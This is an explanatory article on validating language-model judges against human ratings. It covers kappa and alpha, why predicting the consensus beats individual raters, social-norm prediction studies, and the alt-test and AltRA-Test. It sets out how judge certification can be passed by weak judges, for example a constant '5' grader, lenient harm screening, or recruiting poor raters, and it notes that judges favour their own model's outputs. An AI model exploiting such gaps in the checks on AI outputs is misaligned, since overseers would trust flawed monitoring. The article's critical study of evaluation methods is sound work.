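# What agreement with human consensus hides when it is used to certify AI judges

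## How AI judges are checked against human ratings

An AI judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of human raters (many papers call raters annotators or coders). A researcher can build one simply by writing a prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines the method as giving a language model a set of criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described the usual formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and in both cases the researcher can add a correct solution for reference.

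Researchers use AI judges to score benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Developers also use judges in training, where the judge's score serves as the reward and training pushes the model toward outputs that score higher. This requires a judge that returns a number. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one such judge, a model prompted to act as an expert grader. The software limits the grader's score to a set range and treats any reply that isn't a number as zero.

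Safety research also relies on AI judges. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter people, claim to have emotions or fail to disclose that they are machines, and uses an AI judge to decide whether each reply breaks the relevant rule. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) computes all its headline metrics from judges' labels.

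AI judges are attractive because they save expert time. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work products made by AI with the same products made by human experts. A comparison took over an hour. With nine comparisons per task for each model, on 220 tasks, grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a working year. By contrast, the AI judge in *Eudaimonia* issued about 82,000 verdicts on 26 models.

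Certifying an AI judge means deciding, based on a test against human ratings, to rely on it in place of people. For this test, researchers nearly always draw a sample of items, from ten to a thousand in the studies below, and ask people to rate them. They usually reduce the ratings to one label per item and count how often the judge gave that label.

### From five raters to one score

In this invented example, five raters and an AI judge label four chatbot replies as harmless (1), borderline (2) or harmful (3).

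| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority | Median | Mean | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |

Three of the five raters call reply C harmless and two call it harmful, which makes it a disputed item, one on which raters gave clearly different answers. To compare the judge with the group, the researcher needs a consensus label, a single value made from several raters' answers to one item. The majority label is the answer that more than half of the raters gave, here 1 (harmless). The median, the middle answer when all five are put in order, is also 1. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 1.8, which rounds to 2 (borderline), an answer none of the raters chose.

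The judge labelled C harmless, which matches the human label under the majority or the median but not under the rounded mean. Once the majority sets the label, the two votes for "harmful" no longer affect the judge's score. Researchers can also combine the rules. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the majority vote of five experts, or the median when there was no majority.

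Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge gave the consensus label. The judge matches three of the four majority labels in the table, or 75%. Much of this agreement can come from luck or from a habit of giving the same label. If the consensus label is "harmless" for nine replies in ten, a judge that always answers "harmless" scores 90%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label:

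κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the judge gave half the replies a 1 and the other half a 3. The majority labels are 1 for half the replies, 2 for a quarter and 3 for a quarter. If both sets of labels were assigned at random at those rates, they would agree on 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, on 2 with probability 0 × 0.25 = 0, and on 3 with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Chance agreement is therefore 0.375, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0, as it would for the judge that always answers "harmless". Many papers interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial".

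Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the five raters in the table, alpha is 0.24 if the three labels are treated as unordered categories. Kappa and alpha are both agreement coefficients, which measure how far raters agree beyond chance.

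Correlation suits graded scores, such as marks out of 100, and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that marks every item ten points too high can still correlate perfectly. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores across 20 datasets.

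The choice of statistic can decide whether a judge passes. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which tested four judges on situation reports, set a pass mark of 0.7 in its plan but did not name a statistic. All four judges reach 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one does on kappa. Kappa can also be higher than raw agreement when it is weighted to penalise near misses less than distant ones. One judge in the study by Huang, Liu and colleagues gave exactly the experts' label on only 66.7% of items, but its weighted kappa was 0.84 because nearly all its misses were one level off on a five-level scale.

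### Three claims behind "validated against human ratings"

A researcher who reports a good agreement score may be claiming that the judge matches the human consensus, that it does so at least as well as a person, or that it is adequate for oversight. The last claim is the most demanding, because oversight means checking what AI systems do so that people find and correct harmful or wrong behaviour. Researchers often move from one claim to the next without new evidence.

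*AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, compares its judge only with the human consensus. At least two people marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the resulting label 92.67% of the time, which the paper describes as "reliable alignment with human judgment". That seems reasonable for questions with a reference answer, but the paper gives no baseline for the percentage. If careful people would have agreed with each other 99% of the time on such items, 92.67% is mediocre.

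High agreement with people on one task is also weak evidence of high agreement on another. Across the 20 datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 on a set of instruction-following comparisons to −0.24, which is worse than chance, on a set of safety ratings. Toxicity and safety were among the properties with the lowest agreement, partly because models often declined to answer and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. But human raters also had trouble with the safety ratings on which GPT-4o scored −0.24. Individual raters matched their own group's pooled labels with a kappa of only 0.27.

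Comparing an AI judge's ratings with people's provides a standard for assessing the judge. The practice goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, still uses human figures from that work as the reference point for its own judge, although its task is different.

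In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of arguments for banning single-use plastics and used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments was more persuasive. They recruited people online to check its judgments. The 288 who passed the attention checks each chose the better argument in ten pairs from a pool of 50, which gave an average of nearly 58 choices per pair. GPT-5-mini picked the majority's favourite 72.0% of the time. Two people who saw the same pair picked the same argument 56.0% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance, and alpha among the raters was 0.118. Bamberger and colleagues concluded that, for this topic and judge, the model's signal is "well aligned with human judgment".

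People barely agreed on which arguments persuade, and GPT-5-mini could often predict which side slightly more of them would take. This doesn't show that the model judges persuasion better than people do. The two percentages also measure different things, since the judge was compared with a majority and each person with one other person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that pooling human labels by majority raises a model's alpha against them by 0.08 on average. The invented table has the same gap, with the judge matching the majority 75% of the time and pairs of raters matching each other 47.5% of the time. Yet that judge called reply D harmful when only one rater in five did.

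Low agreement among people also gives judges an easy standard to meet. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), judge and human reach a kappa of 0.52 on one coding task, compared with 0.54 between two humans. The paper suggests that the coding distinction itself is hard, which is plausible, but the scores are also compatible with the judge and the humans all being unreliable on that task. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compares like with like by matching the judge against individual people, and finds 68% agreement, compared with 58% between experts. But the comparison rests on 50 judgments of ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may have no advantage over a single expert. Formal tests for replacing a rater with a model account for such uncertainty, and judges passed one of them, *AltRA-Test* (2026), in 71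 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset.

Huang, Liu and colleagues probably ran the most careful of these checks. In their benchmark, AI models try to find scientific laws, and AI judges decide whether a formula repeats a published law from memory, whether it is scientifically valid, and whether it recovers a hidden structure. Five researchers relabelled 135 items for each decision without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model that wrote the formula. The judges' kappas against the pooled expert labels were 0.77 for repetition, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for recovery. Between pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 for repetition, from 0.82 to 0.91 for validity, and from 0.74 to 0.90 for recovery. Since each judge falls inside the human range, Huang, Liu and colleagues take the result as support for using the judges at scale. But on validity, the judge is at the bottom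 of that range, level with the two experts who agreed least, even though it was compared with pooled labels and they were compared only with each other.

Whether a judge is adequate for oversight depends on which errors it makes, but an agreement score counts all errors equally. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports that its judge mostly errs by accepting points that human markers reject, and calls this "a preferable direction of bias" for ranking models. That is defensible for ranking, because being equally lenient toward every model can leave their order unchanged. But when a judge screens outputs for harm, lenient errors let harmful outputs through.

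Average agreement across many kinds of item can also hide low agreement on some of them. In a first check of the *Eudaimonia* judge, it agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 88.9%. Huang, Zhu and colleagues then ran a second study with 20 replies for each rule. On unsolicited flattery, the judge agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Twenty replies is a small sample, but two other AI judges did even worse on them, at 65% each. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity, three people labeled about 1,000 responses. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both between the judges and people and among the people.

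A judge that gets most single decisions right can still produce wrong conclusions when a study chains several decisions together. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* validates the final labels behind its metrics for this reason. Its raters were the first author, three volunteers and two AI models, so part of the evidence for the judges came from other language models. Agreement with people is also limited evidence. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and models may look aligned because similar biases affect both.

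For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built an automated grader on GPT-5 and compared its judgments with those of human experts. Each comparison scored 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was one minus the difference between two scores, so a tie against a clear preference counted as 0.5. The grader reached 65.7% agreement with the experts, who reached 70.8% with each other. Other teams have accepted judges on gaps of that size, but in its public announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI describes the grader as "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and says it does not use the grader to replace them.

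The paper's appendix gives some of the reasons. The agreement figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not handle them, for instance because they required internet access. The grader also agreed less with the experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

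## Why a model that predicts the average beats the people who make it up

When a researcher scores an AI judge against the average of several people's ratings, the judge has an advantage over each person that has little to do with judging well. People's ratings scatter around their average, and the judge only has to be closer to that average than a typical person is. A short calculation shows how large an error the judge can make and still score better.

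### A person's error and a judge's error

Many people could rate the same item, such as a chatbot reply scored for harmfulness from 0 to 9. The item's true average is the mean score it would get if everyone in the rater pool (the population the raters come from) rated it. Each person's rating is that average plus a personal deviation. The deviations average zero across people and have variance s², so s measures how far a typical person's rating is from the true average.

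A researcher now takes one rater out of the panel and scores that held-out rater against the mean of the m others. The person's own deviation adds s² to the expected squared error. The mean of the others isn't exactly the true average either, because their deviations only partly cancel, and this adds s²/m. If people rate independently, the total is:

held-out rater's expected squared error = s² + s²/m

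The judge faces the same target. If its score is a distance d from the true average, the total is:

judge's expected squared error = d² + s²/m

The term s²/m is the same for both, so the judge has the lower expected squared error whenever d is smaller than s. With s = 2 and four other raters, the person's expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. A judge that is always off by 1.5 points, a large error on this scale, still does better, with 2.25 + 1 = 3.25.

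The derivation doesn't depend on why people deviate, so the judge wins by the same margin whether s is large because crowdworkers clicked carelessly or because thoughtful people hold different standards of harm. In the first case the judge may really be the better rater, but in the second the held-out rater has made no mistake. The true average can also be wrong. When most raters miss the same danger, the average reflects their mistake, and a judge that reproduces that average still gets a perfect score.

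If the items' true averages vary less than people's scores for a single item, a judge that gives every item the overall mean score will beat the typical person, even though it doesn't tell items apart.

Language models usually do much better than that, plausibly because they learned from text written by so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes the view that this makes models a distilled form of crowdsourcing. On this view, the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. A model would then have a small d without having better judgment than the people whose views it pools.

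### How many people a judge is worth

Averaging also makes human ratings more accurate. If a typical person deviates from the true average by s, the mean of k people's ratings has an expected squared error of s²/k. A judge with error d is therefore as accurate as the mean of k = s²/d² people. If d is half of s, k is 4, and if d is 90% of s, k is about 1.2. Both judges beat the typical individual, but the mean of a panel of five would beat either of them.

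In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) call this kind of figure rater equivalence, meaning the smallest number of raters whose combined judgment matches a classifier's performance. A judge can beat most individual people and still have a low rater equivalence. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated better with the mean of the other participants than 29 of 36 individuals did, but its rater equivalence was only about two. Adding people to the panel substantially raised the panel's correlation with the population mean. Averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little, presumably because the runs repeat many of the same errors.

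Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, ran a similar test on GPT-4 with four sets of word ratings, such as how concrete or how positive a word is. He recruited new raters and excluded inattentive ones, so that bad human data would not make the model look better than it was. He then averaged the ratings of larger and larger groups until the averages correlated with previously published ratings as well as GPT-4's did. Matching GPT-4 took more than one person on every dataset, but only about two on some. Averaging GPT-4's ratings with people's gave better results than either alone, as expected if the model and the people make partly different errors.

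A certification test that compares the judge with one person at a time does not measure this number. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, had three legal experts grade 50 answers from 0 to 10. It then applied the test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which checks whether a judge represents the remaining raters better than each held-out rater does. The judge did better than all three experts, and *LEXam* concluded that it was a statistically justified replacement for them.

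The experts' grades differed by 1.95 points on average. If their deviations follow a normal distribution, s is about 1.7 points. By the squared-error comparison, a judge could be off by 1.6 points out of 10 on a typical exam answer and still beat the typical expert. The test counts how often each side is closer instead of averaging squared errors, but the judge's advantage comes from the same source. The *LEXam* judge may be much more accurate than that, but beating three experts separately can't show whether it is as accurate as one expert or as five combined.

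### When the labels are split 60/40

The same advantage appears when raters choose between two labels. If every reply in a set splits people 60% to 40%, a randomly chosen person matches the majority label 60% of the time. A judge that always predicts the majority label matches it 100% of the time, so it appears to beat people by 40 percentage points.

Resnick and colleagues argue that when there is no definitive right answer, researchers should score a classifier against one rater at a time and average the results. Scored this way, the majority-predicting judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so the judge's lead falls from 40 points to 8.

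| Comparison on a 60/40 split | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge with the majority | 100% |
| One person with the majority | 60% |
| Judge with one person | 60% |
| One person with another | 52% |

Scoring against individuals removes the inflated 100%, but the judge keeps some of its lead because the majority label is the best guess about a stranger's answer. People who answer for themselves give the minority label 40% of the time, and those answers match fewer of their peers. This scoring therefore still rewards a judge for never giving the minority label. The same holds for squared error with m = 1, where the person's expected error is 2s² and the judge's is d² + s², so the judge still wins whenever d is smaller than s.

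The same arithmetic shrinks GPT-5-mini's lead in the persuasion study by Bamberger and colleagues, where the model matched the majority 72% of the time and people matched each other 56% of the time. If every pair of arguments divided people in the same proportion, 56% agreement between two people would mean a split of about 67 to 33. A single person would then match the majority about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the model. The model would agree with a randomly chosen person about 58% of the time, two points more than another person would. These figures are rough, because real pairs surely differ in how evenly they divide people, but they leave little of the apparent 16-point lead.

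### 555 situations and 555 Americans

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and reading in church. The scenarios paired 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations. The 555 US participants, recruited online in January 2023, varied in age, education and political views. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

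The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario, using up to two decimals. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. Later in 2025 they repeated this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model and participant, they calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the group's mean rating.

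| Model | People beaten | People beaten after rounding | Mean absolute error | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give, made little difference. Participants rated different scenarios, but the results also held when the researchers compared each person with a model on only the scenarios that person had rated.

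The right answer in the study was the average of about 40 people's answers, so the scoring favours whoever predicts the group best. No participant was trying to match that average, and answering sincerely gives a participant no special advantage in predicting the group. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study, nevertheless describes the game as "rigged in favor of humans", since what people typically say defines the right answers.

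In the study, the median standard error of a scenario's mean rating was 0.32, from about 40 ratings. A standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings, s, divided by the square root of their number, so s is about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. (555 people rating 50 scenarios each would give 50 ratings per scenario, not 40, which would put s closer to 2.3.) On a typical scenario, a model could therefore be off by nearly 2 points on a 0 to 9 scale and still have a smaller expected squared error than a participant. If deviations are normally distributed, a typical participant would miss the mean by about 1.6 points in absolute terms, so GPT-4.5 could have doubled its error and still beaten that person.

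Under the same assumptions, and after subtracting the noise in the human means, GPT-4.5 is roughly as accurate as the average of six or seven participants picked at random, and Claude Sonnet 4 is roughly as accurate as the average of four. So a model can beat each of the 555 participants individually and still only match the average of about six of them.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the mean ratings, and GPT-5's explained 91%, so both models clearly predict Americans' average views on manners well. The share of people they beat adds less evidence of this than it seems to, because it depends as much on how far Americans differ from each other as on how accurate the models are.

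### Errors that a good average leaves room for

GPT-4.5 also made some bad mistakes. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, which was 4.7 points below the 7.72 people gave it. It rated reading in church at 2.73 (people gave 6.43) and kissing at the movies at 7.41 (people gave 4.57). The newer models were much closer on waving but made other large errors. Claude Sonnet 4 beat 98% of participants even though its rating for reading in class was 5.74 points too low (about 2, when people gave nearly 8).

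Errors like these hardly affect the overall score. The 4.7-point error adds less than 0.01 to GPT-4.5's mean absolute error of 0.68, because it is one scenario in 555. The ten largest errors together add about 0.06. If a few situations matter far more than the rest, a judge can fail badly on all of them and still keep its rank.

Strimling and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the misses. People may have taken "reading in church" to mean following hymns or scripture, while the models may have interpreted it as reading a novel. Mumbling at the movies sounds rude, but it is the least disruptive way to talk there. The researchers describe these explanations as speculative, and some of the gap may come from how little the short scenario descriptions specify.

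The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model was scored against the same human means, so noise in those means explains some of the correlation, but only about 0.1 by the figures above. The rest is shared error, which limits how much a panel of AI judges can gain from averaging.

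### Were people and models doing the same task?

The models were predicting an average, while the participants were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison. They argue that people who judge something inappropriate are mainly reporting a shared norm, not a personal preference. On this view, each participant was also estimating what society accepts, and distance from the average measures how good the estimate was. The researchers cite studies showing that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments.

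This is plausible for much of the list. Someone who rates fighting at a job interview probably isn't expressing a private taste. But people can disagree with a norm they know well. A participant might think it's fine to bring a dog to a bar while knowing that most people would object. Part of the research cited in the defence concerns pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others privately think. This requires a gap between one's own attitude and one's estimate of everyone else's, and the defence depends on that gap being small.

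The spread of ratings also gives some reason for doubt. The standard errors ran from 0.04 to 0.53, so with 40 ratings the standard deviation s ranged from about 0.3 to 3.4 points. For the defence to hold on the most disputed scenarios, Americans would need to have very different ideas of what other Americans accept. It seems at least as likely that the raters sincerely disagreed or read a short description differently.

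People's ratings deviate from the average partly because they sincerely disagree with the norm and partly because they misjudge it. Asking them to predict the average should remove most of the disagreement and leave the misjudgement. On the rough figures above, sincere disagreement would have to make up about 85% of the variance in people's ratings before a typical person, asked to predict, matched GPT-4.5. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure is nearer 75%. So even if the defence is wrong, the models would probably still beat the typical American at predicting American manners. It is much less clear whether they would beat 96% to 100% of Americans, and Strimling and colleagues themselves propose giving people and models the same prediction task.

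The evidence is better on the models' side of the comparison. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, retested GPT-5 and tested three newer models on scenarios from 90 societies. For 30 of the scenarios, they also asked the models directly how appropriate the behaviour was in a given society, without mentioning any respondents. The models picked out which societies were more or less accepting about as well as when they were asked to predict survey responses, and GPT-5.4's average correlation with the surveys rose from 0.21 to 0.31. This doesn't show how close the direct answers came to each society's average, but it suggests that the models' knowledge of norms doesn't depend on being told to predict a survey. That matters for AI judges because researchers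 usually ask them for a verdict, not a forecast of human opinion.

### The advantage outside the United States

In their main test, Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with 25,422 people who had rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They scored each respondent against the mean of the other respondents in the same society, and each model against the society's mean.

| Model | People beaten in the model's worst society | In the average society | In its best society |
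|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 58% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 46% | 92% |

GPT-5 beat 99% of participants in the American study but only 55% of people in the average society here. The models' mean absolute errors were larger here, at 14% to 19% of the scale's range, compared with 8% to 10% in the American study.

Much of the extra error seems to come from how the models used the scale. On average they rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, and they spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely. They still ranked the scenarios within a society in roughly the right order, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A model can therefore rank behaviours much as people do and still predict the average rating less accurately than half the population. It can also be more accurate overall than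 most people and still be badly wrong about particular cases.

The models were much worse at telling societies apart. For a given scenario, their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey means did. Their average correlation with the real pattern of differences was only 0.23 to 0.33, or at most 0.40 after correcting for noise. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the measured difference between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

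High accuracy within one society can hide this weakness. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost everywhere, so a model can order most scenarios correctly from general knowledge. The human samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

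Models' accuracy is similarly uneven on moral values. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies and gave stereotyped accounts of non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. In the derivation, d and s both depend on whose average the judge has to predict, so a judge that beats nearly every American rater may lose to nearly every rater somewhere else.

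## Tests for replacing human raters with a model

An agreement score has no natural pass mark, so a researcher who reports a kappa of 0.6 still has to decide whether that is high enough to replace human raters. Several teams have proposed statistical tests that replace this judgment with a fixed rule. *LEXam* used one of them, the Alternative Annotator Test, to conclude that an AI judge could replace three legal experts.

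Calderon, Reichart and Dror set out the alt-test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argue that an AI judge can replace a human rater if it represents the other raters about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

The test needs at least three raters, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. It runs as follows:

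1. Leave out one rater. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the judge, and score the held-out rater in the same way. (For numerical ratings, use the root mean squared distance from the remaining ratings.)
2. Find the share of items on which the judge scored at least as well as the held-out rater. This is the judge's advantage probability. The rater's advantage probability is the share on which the rater scored at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
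3. Subtract an allowance, ε (epsilon), from the rater's probability, because people cost more. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Run a paired t-test to see whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the rater's reduced one. If it is, the judge beats that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with stricter significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests. The correction, called Benjamini–Yekutieli, keeps the expected share of false wins at 5% or less.
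6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters the judge beats. At 0.5 or more, the judge passes.

In the invented table of four chatbot replies, rater 2 labelled replies A to D as 1, 3, 3 and 2, where 1 means harmless, 2 borderline and 3 harmful. The judge labelled them 1, 3, 1 and 3. They tie on replies A and B because they gave the same labels. On reply C, the judge's label matches three of the four remaining raters and rater 2's matches one, so the judge wins. On reply D, rater 2's label matches two of the remaining raters and the judge's matches one, so rater 2 wins. Each did at least as well as the other on three of the four replies, so both advantage probabilities are 0.75.

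The last two columns below assume that the same pattern held over 400 replies, since four are far too few for a t-test.

| Rater left out | Judge's advantage | Rater's advantage | Judge wins if ε = 0 | Judge wins if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

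The judge beats four out of five raters with the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, and passes with a winning rate of 0.8. Without the allowance, it beats two and fails.

The allowance matters as much on real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, all four failed on all but one dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. The suggested values lie between these two, and the largest is for replacing experts, because their time costs the most. A judge can therefore do clearly worse than most of the experts on a panel and still pass. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, for example by the consequences of mistakes.

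### The judge with a perfect score

Calderon and colleagues also prove (Theorem 1) that a judge gets the best possible result on their test, an advantage probability of 1 against every rater, if it always gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the mean.

For labels, a judge that gives the majority label ties with any held-out rater who chose the same label. If the rater chose another label, that label had at most as many votes as the majority label. Leaving the rater out removes one vote from the rater's label and none from the judge's, so the judge agrees with more of the remaining raters. A similar argument applies to numerical ratings, because the mean has the smallest total squared distance from all the ratings.

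The test rewards a judge for predicting the consensus, and any good predictor of an average has an advantage over individual raters. On disputed items, the test can reward the wrong answer. Suppose four raters call a reply harmless and a fifth correctly calls it harmful. A judge that says "harmful" loses to each of the four on this item and ties with the fifth. A judge that says "harmless" ties with the four and beats the fifth. The judge that gives the wrong answer therefore does better against all five raters.

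### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. When the prompt contained no examples, the models passed in 25 of the 56 model-dataset pairs. With other prompting techniques, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

The exception was MT-Bench, where no model passed even with the expert allowance of 0.2. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on this set of chatbot comparisons more often than the experts agreed with each other. The failures may be partly due to the data, since there were few comparisons and each had only about two raters. But the result shows how much a verdict on the same task can depend on the test.

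A pass on a whole dataset can also hide failures on parts of it. Six students rated the skin lesions on five features related to melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students when Calderon and colleagues pooled the features. When they tested each feature separately, the model still beat all six on the two colour features, but it beat only one student on asymmetry and none on irregular borders.

### A judge that always answers 5

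One of the ten datasets, SummEval, contains machine-written summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5 on qualities including consistency, meaning whether the summary's facts match the article's. The majority rating for consistency was 5 for 89% of the summaries.

Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge that answers 5 every time, and so never identifies an inconsistent summary, would pass their test on these ratings. Whenever the majority rating is 5, this judge ties with or beats the held-out expert, so its advantage probability is at least 0.89 even if it loses on every other summary. The expert's can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 0.11, well within the allowance of 0.2 for experts.

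One real model, the small open model Mistral 7B, came close to this. It gave 97% of the summaries a 5 for consistency and beat all three experts, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but it gave a 5 only about a third of the time and beat none of the experts. GPT-4o is surely the better judge for finding bad summaries.

The proposed correction weights each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that every label counts equally. Because four labels account for nearly all the majority ratings here, the constant judge's advantage probability could then be as low as about 0.25, and the judge would fail. However, in a sample of 100 summaries, about 11 would carry three quarters of the weight. The formula from Calderon and colleagues would put the effective sample size at about 14, which is too small for a firm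 result.

This correction doesn't help with minority opinions, because an item's weight depends on its majority label. If one rater in five flags a reply as hateful, the majority label is still "not hateful". For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items that a single rater flagged, to raters who are more sensitive or belong to a minority group, or to particular labels such as hate speech. They report no results for these options. Each would also require the researcher to decide in advance whose judgment counts more, and that choice could change the verdict.

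Recruiting poor raters is an easier way to get a pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed, and to use a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low.

### Swapping one rating in a panel

The alt-test also requires the same people to rate many of the items. Many datasets don't meet this condition, because crowdworkers often rate only a few items and some datasets don't record who gave which rating. *AltRA-Test*, published by Omar, Dror and colleagues in November 2026, therefore introduces a test that doesn't use raters' identities. The team includes all three creators of the alt-test.

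Their procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these human panels, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. The judge may lower alpha by up to a set margin:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The judge is allowed to lower alpha by up to 0.01 when the human raters' alpha is 0.9, and by up to 0.08 when it is 0.2. Omar and colleagues repeated the sampling 300 times in their experiments. A judge passes if the drop stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repeats.

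Because alpha corrects for chance, this test is much harder for a constant judge to pass. Suppose that 89% of human ratings are fives, the rest all share one other label, and human alpha is 0.6. Replacing one rating in three with an automatic 5 would lower alpha to about 0.27, but the margin allows a drop of only 0.04.

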